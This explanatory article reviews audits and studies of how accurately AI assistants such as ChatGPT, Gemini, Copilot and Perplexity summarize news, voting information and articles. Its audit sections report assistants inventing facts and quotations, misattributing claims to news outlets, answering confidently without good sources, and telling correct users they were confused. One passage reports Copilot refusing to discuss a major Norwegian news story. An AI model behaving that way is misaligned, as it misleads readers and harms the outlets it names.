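# Accuracy of AI assistants that summarize news and scientific findings

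## How assistants make summaries and how summaries go wrong

AI assistants are chatbots and similar tools that answer questions or summarize text in their own words. ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Perplexity are the best known. They run on large language models, which are programs trained on huge collections of text to predict the next word. Most assistants can also search the web before they answer. People use them to follow the news or learn what a scientific study found, often without opening the article or paper.

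Researchers and news organizations have tested how well these summaries match the originals and the facts, with conflicting results. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters examined assistants' answers for *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service media. They found a significant issue, meaning a fault serious enough to mislead a reader, in almost half of the answers. Several academic tests in 2026 found that the same kind of product was right about nine times in ten. Interpreting these figures requires some knowledge of what the products are, how they produce answers, and what testers count as an error.

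### Four kinds of product

A chatbot with web search answers a question in a few sentences or paragraphs, usually with links to the pages it used. The user chooses to ask and can ask again.

An AI search summary is an AI-written answer that a search engine places above its ordinary results. Google's AI Overviews are the most familiar example. Most people who see one wanted or expected a list of links. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of its yearly Digital News Report, Google turns AI Overviews off for some news queries, particularly those about breaking stories, and shows a row of original articles instead. Searches for the background to the same events can still bring up an AI Overview.

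Browser tools summarize the page a reader has open. The reader clicks a button, and a summary of the article or paper appears beside the text. Phone notification summaries are the shortest form. The phone's software condenses one or more alerts from a news app into a line or two on the lock screen. The reader has not asked a question and may see the summary before the alerts.

Estimates of how many people get news from AI vary considerably with the wording of the question. In *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, Haner (2026) reported for the Pew Research Center that 15% of US adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9% a year earlier. Another 20% did so rarely and 65% never, and only 1% named chatbots as their preferred way of getting news. Search summaries reach far more people. Using the same survey, Eddy (2026) reported in *Americans Increasingly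 Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of adults see them at least sometimes. The share who see them often or extremely often rose from 45% in 2025 to 59%, though Eddy notes that people may simply have become better at noticing them. That question covered searches of every kind, so the audience for AI search summaries of news must be smaller than 77%, but these figures don't show how much smaller.

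Figures from other countries follow the same pattern. The Reuters Institute found that weekly use of chatbots for news had risen from 7% to 10% across its markets, and was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. Just 1% of people called AI their main source of news. The growth came largely from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from Southern and Eastern Europe. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, noted that the same data showed no rise in Britain or the United States. Pew did find an American increase, but it measured use "at least sometimes", a looser test than weekly use, and asked later in the year, which may explain the difference.

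A second Reuters Institute survey, the *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, covered nine countries, including Argentina, Japan, France and the United States. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026), by one of its researchers, reports that 57% of respondents had seen or used AI-generated search answers in the previous week, and 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news, a format that news organizations now put on their own articles. In the six countries with earlier data, 9% used AI for news, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024. None of these figures covers browser tools or phone notifications separately.

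Haner also found that 57% of Americans who ever get news from chatbots at least sometimes see information they think is inaccurate. This figure could overstate the real error rate, if users mistake unwelcome facts for false ones, or understate it, since a fluent mistake about an unfamiliar subject is hard to notice. In Simon's survey, 72% of the people who used AI for news said they trusted it. In the 27 markets where the Reuters Institute asked, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original story. About 9% of respondents in those markets used chatbots for news, so by their own account somewhat fewer than half of those users regularly look at the source.

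### From question to answer

Google gives developers who build on its Gemini models a published record of how the system processes the question "Who won the euro 2024?" A question about a war or a drug trial goes through the same steps, and help pages for ChatGPT describe a similar process.

The model first determines whether a search would improve the answer. In Google's record, it generates a short note that the result of the final is needed. Without a search, the model answers from what it retained from its training, which ends at a fixed date, so it usually can't answer a question about this week's news correctly.

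The model then writes one or more search queries, in this case "UEFA Euro 2024 winner". The search engine normally receives these instead of the user's own sentence. Google mentions "Spain vs England Euro 2024 final score" as another query that the same question might produce. That query already includes the finalists, which the model must have remembered or just read. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives a scientific example, in which a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target CCR8, a protein. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after seeing the results, for the narrower "CHS-114 conference 2025", which names one drug. In rewriting the request, the model has interpreted "latest" as a year, and a wrong year would tilt the results toward old pages. OpenAI adds that ChatGPT may also use the user's approximate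 location and saved facts about the user when it rewrites a query, so two people who type the same words may set off different searches.

In retrieval, the assistant searches for and selects the pages it will answer from. The selection depends on which pages a search service can find and how it ranks them. ChatGPT sends some queries to outside search companies; for business and university accounts, OpenAI names Microsoft's Bing. A website is eligible for ChatGPT's results only if it also allows OpenAI's crawler, the program that reads and indexes pages. A newspaper that blocks the crawler therefore risks being left out of the answer, which the assistant then bases on other sites.

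Google says little about how passages are selected, only that the model processes the search results and synthesizes the information. Because web pages are long, one common design cuts them into passages of a few paragraphs, scores each passage against the query, and gives the model only those with the best scores. This reduces the amount of text the model has to process, but it can leave out qualifications, which tend to come late in news and science writing. For example, a sentence in the twentieth paragraph that reads "the police have since withdrawn this account" may never reach the model.

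The model then writes new sentences word by word instead of pasting the passages together. The question, the passages and what the model learned in training all influence its choice of words, and the text doesn't show which of these a given word came from. In Google's example, the output is two sentences, one on Spain's 2–1 win over England and one on its record fourth title.

Last, the system attaches links. The first sentence, which occupies characters 0 to 56 of the answer, gets a link to Al Jazeera, and the second gets one to UEFA, European football's governing body. Each citation in Google's record contains a web address, a page title, and start and end positions. It has no field for whether the page supports the sentence. A link shows only that the system has associated a page with a stretch of text, so a reader has to open the page to check the claim. OpenAI recommends doing this and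 warns that search results and citations "can be incomplete, outdated, or incorrect".

Summarizing a text that the user supplies is a narrower task than answering an open question. When a reader clicks the summary button in a browser or pastes a paper into a chatbot, the assistant doesn't have to search for a source, so it can't choose an unreliable outlet or an outdated article. It only has to decide which parts of the text to keep and how to reword them. A tester can then check the summary line by line against the original. Answers to open questions are harder to check because different pages may support different answers, and the search may have missed the best page. The tester has to establish the facts independently before marking an answer right or wrong.

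The two tasks can overlap. A model may add material from its training data to a summary of a supplied text. Google also lets developers combine web search with a tool that reads specified web addresses, so that one answer draws on both. In the Reuters Institute's survey, the most common use of chatbots for news is asking follow-up questions (42% of users, against 34% who ask for a summary). A conversation can start with a supplied article and move to open questions by the second message.

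### Accuracy, faithfulness and attribution

An answer is accurate if what it states matches the facts. A summary is faithful if it matches its source, whether or not the source is right. Accuracy and faithfulness usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

A summary can be faithful to its source and still be inaccurate. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of real errors that the BBC and the EBU published alongside their audit, includes an example. A tester at CBC, the Canadian public broadcaster, asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot answered that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden was still waiting to join. It correctly relayed the 2023 CBC article it cited, but Sweden had joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members by the time of the test.

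When asked whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, ChatGPT attributed to Janne Toivonen, a reporter at the Finnish broadcaster Yle, the claim that Orbán had, among other things, restricted media freedom and weakened the independence of the judiciary. Toivonen's article does not discuss the independence of the judiciary. ChatGPT therefore misreported the article, although its description of Hungary was not far wrong, since European Union institutions had complained about judicial independence there for years.

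Misattribution is crediting a statement to a person, outlet or study that did not make it. Even a true statement can be credited to the wrong source. Copilot told testers at the German broadcaster ZDF that, according to an analysis by ZDF's news service, climate change had significantly increased the risk of forest fires around Los Angeles. ZDF had in fact reported a claim by Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the "critics" who argue that Orbán has undermined democratic institutions. SVT's evaluator called the answer "deeply troubling" because SVT had taken no such position and, as a public broadcaster, has a duty of impartiality.

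Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist include faithfulness in their definition of accuracy. An error of fact counts against an answer, and so does misrepresenting a source it cites. This is sensible for an editor, since both mislead the audience. But an "accuracy" score based on this definition measures something different from the score of a test that only compares answers with the right answer.

### The broadcasters' list of errors

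The catalogue is based on more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, which journalists in 18 countries evaluated in June and July 2025. All four products have changed models since, so the examples show what forms errors take but are weak evidence of how often they occur now. Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist sort the errors into 38 "failure modes", and one answer can show several. Most of these failure modes fall into ten broad types.

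*Invented facts* have no basis in any cited source. ChatGPT named Shropshire and parts of Dorset as regions with bird flu zones where poultry had to stay indoors, but the whole of England, Scotland and Wales was in a prevention zone, and Shropshire had no order to keep birds inside. In an answer about a strike by refuse collectors, Perplexity made up two quotations, one from the Unite union and one from Birmingham City Council, and put one of them under the heading "Key quotes".

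*Infidelity to sources* means that a source exists but the answer distorts it. Gemini's answer described Donald Trump's tariffs on Canada and Mexico as applying to "fentanyl-related items", but the White House page it cited described tariffs that punished the two countries for not acting against fentanyl trafficking. Some distortions are milder. A Spanish evaluator objected that ChatGPT described the French politician Jordan Bardella as lacking "experience" where the source suggested a lack of "preparation".

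*Outdated statements* were once true but no longer are, as in the NATO answer. In May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope even though it had retrieved and cited a source that reported his death and Leo XIV's election. *Wrong chronology* is a related error in which the answer puts events in the wrong order or fails to account for the present date. A Copilot answer from June 2025 described two stranded astronauts as "expected to return" in February 2025, although they were already home.

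*Wrong causal relations* are causal links that the evidence doesn't support. Copilot implied that public reaction to Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute had led to his departure as an adviser to Trump. *Wrong scope* means that a summary extends a claim or changes what it covers. ChatGPT said there were seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", but that was the number for the UK alone. Perplexity said surrogacy was banned in the Czech Republic, when the country has no law on it. Researchers have separately studied the same error in summaries of research, where a result about some patients becomes a claim about patients in general.

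*Missing context* can make a summary misleading even when every word is true. ChatGPT told a Belgian tester that of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024, climate change had intensified 25. According to the source, only 29 of the 219 had enough data to judge, so the proportion was 25 out of 29, not the roughly one in nine that the answer implied. *Opinion given as fact* often results from a similar omission, when the summary leaves out who said something. Copilot presented the White House's explanation of its tariff formula as fact, although several economists had refuted it. Copilot also stated that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history, without attributing the claim to the Czech politician Alexandr Vondra, whose interview was the source.

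*Faulty sourcing* is the largest group, with 14 of the 38 entries. Some answers have no links. Others link to pages that never existed, which the Norwegian broadcaster NRK disliked because, on polarizing subjects, readers might conclude that it had quietly deleted an article. Perplexity cited a Dutch satirical site in an answer about Musk's salute. Copilot relied on a BBC page from 2006 when it said that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford". Gemini supported a statement about Greenland with a link to another Gemini conversation. In other cases, the link leads to a real, respectable page that does not contain the claim.

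A summary has an *overconfident tone* when it presents a matter with more certainty than the evidence allows. For example, ChatGPT wrote without attribution that Marine Le Pen's situation marked a turning point in French politics.

Some entries are more open to dispute than others. The number of NATO members is a matter of record, but tone, emphasis and the right number of links depend on editorial taste, and Yezza, Fletcher and Verckist concede that calling a source unreliable is "inherently a question of judgement". One entry classifies Gemini's statement that slowing climate change requires a rapid cut in emissions to zero as editorializing. A climate scientist might well have accepted the statement as a summary of the physics. The stronger complaint is that Gemini credited it to the German broadcaster ARD without linking to anything ARD had published. The evaluators also worked for the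 organizations whose journalism the assistants were retelling, which gave them expert knowledge of the sources but also a stake in the result.

### A worked example

The following news item is invented.

> *Harwick Courier, 14 May 2026.* Harwick council closed the Mill Lane footbridge on Tuesday after an inspector found corrosion in two of its eleven steel hangers. The town's four other footbridges remain open, and the council has put up a temporary crossing 200 metres upstream. The council's engineer, Tom Okafor, does not yet know the cause but said road salt is one possibility. Repairs will cost about £240,000, and the council hopes to reopen the bridge in September. Dana Reyes, the council's opposition leader, called the closure "years overdue". In March the council cut its maintenance budget by 6%.

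A resident asks a chatbot with web search what has happened to the bridge. The search returns this item and also a *Courier* article from 2024, which put the cost of repairs at £180,000. The chatbot replies:

> Harwick has closed its footbridges after an inspector found corrosion in eleven steel hangers. Road salt caused the damage, which led to a cyclist's injury in April. The closure was years overdue, and the council has since cut its maintenance budget by 6%. Repairs will cost £180,000, and the bridge will definitely reopen in September.

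The reply ends with one link, to the *Courier*'s home page. It is fluent and about half as long as the original, but at least ten things are wrong with it.

| In the reply | In the news item | Type of error | Where it could have entered |
|---|---|---|---|
| "its footbridges" | One bridge closed, four open | Wrong scope | Query writing, if a query about "footbridges" brought back passages on all five; otherwise writing |
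| "in eleven steel hangers" | Two of eleven | Infidelity to the source | Writing |
| "Road salt caused the damage" | Cause unknown, salt a possibility | Wrong causal relation | Writing |
| "a cyclist's injury in April" | Nothing of the kind | Invented fact | Writing |
| "was years overdue" | The view of an opposition politician | Opinion given as fact | Writing |
| "has since cut" | The cut came in March, before the closure | Wrong chronology | Selection of passages, if the last sentence arrived without the article's date; otherwise writing |
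| "£180,000" | About £240,000 | Outdated statement | Retrieval of the 2024 article |
| "will definitely reopen" | The council hopes so | Overconfident tone | Writing |
| No word of the temporary crossing | A crossing 200 metres upstream | Missing context | Selection of passages, or writing |
| Link to a home page | Not applicable | Faulty sourcing | Attachment of links |

If the resident had instead opened the article and clicked the browser's summary button, the assistant would have had no 2024 article to take the old price from. The link would hardly have mattered, because the article was already on the screen. The other eight errors could still have happened.

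Several rows of the table give two possible origins for an error. The sentence about the temporary crossing may never have reached the model, in which case the search system needs fixing, or the model may have received it and left it out, in which case a better search wouldn't help. An outside tester who sees only the finished answer and its link can't tell which happened, so studies that divide errors between searching and writing need some view of what the assistant retrieved. A count of errors also doesn't show how much each one harms the reader. The wrong price would do this resident little harm, but the missing crossing might mean a long detour on foot.

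## The case that assistants are unreliable for news

Public broadcasters and fact-checkers have made the strongest case against relying on assistants for news. They argue that assistants often make serious errors in every language and product the broadcasters tested. Assistants state wrong answers as confidently as right ones, so readers have little chance of telling them apart. Because the answers name real news organizations as their sources, the errors also reduce trust in those organizations. The EBU concludes that assistants "are still not a reliable way to access and consume news".

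Most of the evidence comes from two audits (systematic outside tests of a product's answers) that broadcasters published in 2025. The assistants now run on newer models, so the case in late 2026 also depends on more recent and narrower tests, many of them about elections.

### The BBC's first audit

In December 2024, the BBC asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and told them to use BBC News articles where possible. Owen (2025), who covered the audit for Harvard's Nieman Lab, reports that the BBC opened its website to the assistants during the test. BBC journalists with expertise in each topic then judged the answers on criteria including accuracy, impartiality and the treatment of BBC reporting.

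In February 2025, the BBC reported that its journalists had found significant issues in 51% of the AI assistants' answers. Digital Content Next (2025), a trade body for publishers, noted that the share was 91% when minor faults were included. Gemini made errors in using BBC sources in 34% of its answers, Copilot in 27%, Perplexity in 17% and ChatGPT in 15%. In one case, Gemini wrongly stated that Britain's National Health Service discourages vaping as a way to quit smoking.

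Advanced Television's *Study* (2025) reports two narrower results. Of the answers that cited BBC content, 19% introduced factual errors, such as wrong numbers or dates. Of the quotations credited to BBC articles, 13% either differed from the original or did not exist in it. These figures are harder to dispute than the 51% because anyone can check whether a quotation is in an article, while journalists can disagree about whether an answer gives enough context.

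Deborah Turness, then chief executive of BBC News, accused AI companies of "playing with fire", Press Gazette reported. She said assistants did not separate facts from opinions or current reports from archive material, and tended to add their own opinions.

### The audit in 18 countries

The first results came from one broadcaster in one language and might have been peculiar to the BBC, so the BBC and the EBU repeated the test with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They based 30 core questions on audiences' searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?" and "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" They chose subjects that as many of the broadcasters as possible had published something about, and did not pick questions to trip the assistants up.

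Each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of the same four assistants between 24 May and 10 June 2025, and asked the assistants to use its own reporting where possible. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from their websites lifted the blocks while they collected the answers. 271 journalists marked 2,709 answers to the core questions, without knowing which assistant had written each one. They also marked 353 answers to questions on local or national stories, which are not included in the headline figures.

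Journalists rated each answer on each criterion as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They judged the answer by the facts on the day the assistant gave it, so later developments did not count against it. Project staff at each broadcaster then checked that clear evidence supported every significant issue.

The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and a problem of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, affecting 31% of answers, with problems such as missing links and claims that the linked page did not support. Accuracy, which covers facts and quotations, came next at 20%. The table gives the shares for each assistant. The rows on facts, quotations and context come from the EBU's published counts.

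| Answers with a significant issue | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of any kind | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% | 45% |
| Sourcing | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% | 31% |
| Facts, leaving out quotations | 20% | 18% | 14% | 16% | 17% |
| Quotations, in answers that had any | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% | 12% |
| Context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% | 14% |

Gemini raised the headline figure considerably. Without it, about 34% of answers would have had a significant issue. Its poor result came mainly from sourcing, although it had the fewest significant problems with plain facts. In 42% of its answers, it gave no link to a specific page. In 54%, it used phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" but either gave no link or linked to another outlet. The EBU suspects that the request to use a particular broadcaster's reporting caused this, and that Gemini complied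 only in its wording. Few people add such a request to an everyday question, so the 72% figure may overstate how often ordinary users encountered this problem.

The factual errors don't depend on the request in the same way. Copilot told the Dutch broadcaster NOS that the current pope was Francis and, in the same answer, that Francis had died on 21 April 2025. Gemini told the BBC that it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. The BBC also asked about Peter Sullivan, a British man who spent more than 38 years in prison before a court quashed his murder conviction. ChatGPT answered that the police had reopened their investigation after his exoneration. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began during his appeal. The journalist who marked the answer called it "materially unfair to Merseyside Police" and said it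 would have led to an editorial complaint.

How often assistants failed depended heavily on the question. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, as did 47% of answers about the death toll in Myanmar, compared with 9% of answers about the number of countries hosting the 2026 World Cup. The hard questions involved changing figures, long chains of events or claims that only one side accepted, all of which are common in news. The EBU adds that it had to settle its questions well in advance, so the audit probably contained fewer breaking stories than the BBC's first audit.

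In the BBC's own part of the data, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers in the first audit to 37% of 237. Answers that blurred fact and opinion fell from 12% to 3%, and those with too little context fell from 22% to 13%. Answers with significant accuracy issues fell less, from 31% to 25%, and a change that small could be due to chance in samples of this size. Gemini accounted for much of the improvement, while ChatGPT and Perplexity showed none.

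Two differences between the rounds complicate the comparison. The BBC tested paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round but free ones in the second, which could hide some progress. The second round also used slower-moving questions, which could exaggerate progress.

### Languages and products

The EBU summarizes the audit by saying that AI "routinely misrepresents news content" whatever the language, territory or product. The audit produced 23 sets of results, each with about 120 answers, including separate Finnish and Swedish sets from Yle, the Finnish broadcaster. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% in the best set to 67% in the worst. The share with a significant accuracy issue ranged from 8% to 40%.

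Even the best set had a serious fault in about one answer in four. The differences between sets are harder to interpret. Assistants may be weaker in languages that are scarce in their training data, or may find fewer good pages to draw on. But different journalists marked each set, and some may have been stricter than others despite shared instructions and examples. The EBU did not design the audit to rank languages. It did find that assistants left out links altogether less often in English than in other languages, a difference that can be measured without judgement.

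The evidence about products is stronger. All four assistants had significant issues with accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations, in 18% to 22% of their answers. The rates were similar even though the four companies use different search systems, so it is hard to blame the errors on one badly built product.

Some of the EBU's examples are less convincing. ChatGPT's answer to Radio-Canada was that Trump's trade war mainly targeted Canada and Mexico, while Perplexity's answer to VRT in Belgium was that it mainly targeted the European Union. The EBU suggests that answers may change with the user's location, but the difference could lie in the product.

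### Confident answers

Assistants rarely decline to answer, though they would do less harm if they declined when they lacked good sources. Across 3,113 questions in the 2025 audit, they declined only 17 times, or 0.5%, compared with 3% in the BBC's first round. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, saw a larger shift in its tests, which ask chatbots about claims known to be false. In August 2024, the chatbots gave no answer to 31% of its prompts. A year later they answered every prompt and were wrong 35% of the time. Because the tests use false claims, that rate doesn't show how often chatbots err on ordinary questions.

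OpenAI researchers cited by the EBU argue that models learn to guess because training and testing usually reward a correct guess and give nothing for admitting uncertainty. A BBC journalist similarly complained that a Gemini answer filled a gap with explanation when a good reporter would have written that nobody yet knew.

Assistants can also confidently tell users they are mistaken when the users are right. Two American astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft had malfunctioned. When Yle asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini denied that this had happened and suggested that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar answer, adding that misinformation might also explain the user's "confusion".

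Readers could check answers themselves, but the journalists reported that checking a single one could take several hours, partly because the links were so often unhelpful. Perplexity gave VRT an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico with nine VRT links. Only three were relevant, and the others included a 2012 article about a mumps outbreak. A long list of links makes an answer look well researched, and Yle's staff called such links "ceremonial citations".

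The broadcasters want assistants to follow something closer to ordinary reporting practice, stating what is known and marking what isn't. They don't want more refusals across the board, and they also criticized Copilot for refusing to discuss the Frosta case, in which a doctor in a small Norwegian town was accused of abusing patients. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK considered it one of the country's biggest stories of the past year.

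### Harm to the outlets named

Of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster's work, 15% contained significant inaccuracies in the material they drew from it. For example, the Swiss broadcaster SRF had reported that the European Union was reluctant to criticize Hungary, but ChatGPT cited that report as its source for saying that the EU had repeatedly raised concerns about Hungarian democracy.

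In other cases, the broadcaster had said nothing on the subject. Perplexity found no mention of Elon Musk's alleged Nazi salute on the website of the Georgian broadcaster GPB and concluded that, according to GPB, Musk had not made one. When Radio France asked the same question, Gemini relied on a comedy segment from one of the broadcaster's programmes. Gemini presented a lewd joke as reporting, altered a quotation, and linked to a video from the British newspaper *The Telegraph*.

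The broadcasters fear that audiences will hold such answers against them. In a survey by the BBC and the polling company Ipsos, published alongside the audit, 42% of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors. Respondents blamed the AI company, but they also blamed the outlet because they thought a trusted organization should protect the use of its name. Just over a third of adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarize information accurately.

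The 42% figure is based on what people expect they would do, which is weaker evidence than a measured fall in trust. It also seems to conflict with the point about confidence, since readers who don't notice an error have no reason to blame anyone for it. But some errors do damage only if the reader doesn't notice them. Someone who believes Gemini's answer about SVT and Orbán may come to see the Swedish broadcaster as partisan without ever learning that the assistant made a mistake.

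### Newer models: the fact-checkers' tests

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has tested newer models than those in the two audits, which could be dismissed as obsolete. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, its staff put the same questions to leading models every day for ten weeks. Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* (2026) gives the number of models as five. Full Fact's first results cover 22 questions, from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers.

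Its fact-checkers scored the answers on five criteria. Factuality and timeliness concern whether an answer is correct and up to date. Transparency covers sources and the admission of uncertainty. Consistency means giving materially the same answer from day to day and however the user words the question. Civic responsibility includes giving answers on democratic questions that are balanced and don't spread misinformation. The broadcasters collected each answer only once, so their audits could not measure consistency.

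The models answered many of the questions accurately, and none repeated the main falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive subjects. Their failures clustered in two areas. They sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. They also had trouble with rules that differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and several models described one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. Such errors are easy to make with prescription charges, which most working-age adults in England pay but nobody in the other three nations does.

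Both weaknesses affect answers about what people are entitled to and what they must do, which Full Fact stresses when explaining why outdated answers matter. It also found that some models credited their sources more openly than others. Models were clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer altogether.

Two months earlier, in August 2026, Full Fact (2026) got worse results with a different kind of question. It asked chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, on subjects including wars, AI-generated images and quarrels in the royal family. It asked once before publishing its own fact check of each claim and again afterwards. Several models gave misinformation both times.

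Answers given before the fact check was published are easier to excuse, since there may have been little reliable material to find. After that, a correct account was online, and the assistants either failed to find it or did not use it. Fresh rumours may be harder for them than the long-running political subjects of the October benchmark, on which many corrections are available. As with NewsGuard's tests, the questions were chosen in a way that makes the result a measure of how assistants handle falsehoods, not of how often they err in everyday use.

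### Newer models: voting and elections

Elections are a useful test subject because official answers exist and the harm from errors is obvious. The largest such test covered the US midterm elections of November 2026. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it from the consultancy Dewey Digital, which collected more than 150,000 answers about 63 close races from ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features, AI Overviews and AI Mode. Dewey Digital took the questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so they resemble what voters type.

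Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, report that, in a sample from October, 13.9% of answers about how, when and where to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. They also report that 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step. Across questions of all kinds, 5.1% of answers had a clear factual error, and 10.9% had a clear error or a misleading claim.

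The products' accuracy varied far more than it had in the broadcasters' audit. About a third of Claude's answers on voting were incorrect or out of date, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each product supplied an equal share of the sample, the other four averaged about 7%. This weakens the claim that error rates are similar across products, though voters who use the worse ones still face high error rates.

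According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), by 20 October, before the vote, ChatGPT was drawing on official registration deadlines and polling places compiled by the nonprofit Democracy Works.

Language made a difference here too, so low refusal rates are not universal. From September, the testers asked some of the questions in Spanish in Arizona, Nevada and Texas. The products refused, returned an error or gave no answer to 32% of the Spanish voting questions, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

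Other election tests produced both similar and higher figures. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, also asked general questions in English about voting in the midterms. It found 29% of the answers incomplete, inaccurate or outdated. It found that 12% could have seriously misled a voter, close to the 13.9% that Innovating for the Public Good found wrong or outdated. An additional 16% were accurate but left out something useful, such as a deadline or a way to prove identity. GPT-5.5 was the most accurate model, while Muse Spark twice gave the election date as 4 November, a day late.

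A May 2026 study by the company Forum AI tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on questions about politics and world affairs. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections had at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* cites research in which chatbots wrongly answered 34% of questions about Scotland's election that month. They mixed up candidates, misstated the ID rules and gave the wrong date for the vote. Democracy Works supplies election data to AI companies, so it has an interest in showing that chatbots need such data.

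Some wrong answers repeated errors in their sources. On 20 October, a polling firm called Wedgewood Polls admitted inventing its data. By then, its figures had reached the polling averages of *The New York Times* and others. *Fake Polls, Misleading AI Answers* (Innovating for the Public Good, 2026) found the figures in AI answers about 15 races. Professional poll-watchers were fooled too, so the episode is little evidence about assistants in particular, but it does show how they can pass a false figure on to people who would never have looked up a poll.

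The newer tests found lower error rates, at least on voting rules, which weakens the broadcasters' argument. The EBU anticipated this. It wrote in 2025 that if assistants kept improving, people would have to decide what level of performance was "good enough". It argued that rarer errors can still do serious harm when they concern health, security, conflict or the law, and that people may check answers less as they come to trust them more. It conceded that news organizations make the same types of mistakes, but said they have procedures for acknowledging and correcting them. Someone who gets a wrong polling date from a chatbot will usually not receive a correction, whereas a newspaper can print one for all its readers.

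## The case that assistants are broadly accurate

Other researchers take a more favourable view of the same products. Some have tested assistants on summarizing an article that the reader already has open, which is a narrower task than answering the open questions that the broadcasters asked. Others argue that an error rate means little on its own, because people who don't ask an assistant often turn to search results, which can mislead them too. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026) describes an audit of six chatbots that also supports the favourable view, with scores above 90% on questions about the day's news.

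### Article summaries in the browser

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, tested the summary features of Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's browser, Comet. They drew 1,000 political articles, published between January 2024 and June 2025, from each of 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. In February and March 2026, a script opened the articles in each browser and asked for the default summary. All three browsers produced a usable summary for 13,777 articles, giving the researchers 41,331 summaries to check.

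GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, checked the summaries. It first split each summary into sentences that make sense on their own, replacing words such as "he" with a name. It then compared each sentence with the article and labelled it supported if the article contains all its facts, contradicted if at least one fact conflicts with the article, or unverifiable if the article neither confirms nor rules out at least one fact. A summary's accuracy score is the share of its sentences that are supported. The score measures faithfulness to the article, since nobody checked whether the articles were right.

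Under this method, a single unsupported detail fails a whole sentence, but omissions don't lower the score. A summary of the Harwick bridge story that left out the temporary crossing could still score 100%.

Human annotators labelled 880 sentences from 90 summaries to test GPT-5.5's labels, and the model agreed with them on 94%. Two annotators had independently labelled 269 of the sentences and agreed on 87%, so careful readers also differ over whether an article supports a sentence.

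| | Edge | Comet | Chrome | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences the article supported | 88.3% | 83.4% | 76.6% | 82.8% |
| Sentences it could not verify | 9.9% | 14.3% | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Sentences it contradicted | 1.8% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Summaries with every sentence supported | 25.3% | 42.1% | 12.1% | 26.5% |

Xia and colleagues conclude that AI summaries of news are "more accurate than widely feared". Accuracy hardly varied with the outlet's politics, and by subject it ranged only from 81% for articles about guns to 86% for those about the courts. It varied more between browsers, though the comparison was not quite even because the researchers used Edge with an institutional subscription and the other two browsers without one.

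But the last row of the table shows that nearly three-quarters of the summaries had at least one sentence that the article did not fully support. Comet had the most summaries without errors, even though Edge had the higher average. This could happen if Comet's summaries are shorter or its errors are concentrated in fewer summaries.

The figures also leave out some failures. The researchers discarded more than 600 Chrome summaries because the page had shown a CAPTCHA, a test that blocks automated visitors, instead of the article. Chrome had still generated plausible summaries. People browsing normally see far fewer CAPTCHAs than a script does, but they would have no warning if this happened to them.

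### Where the summaries went wrong

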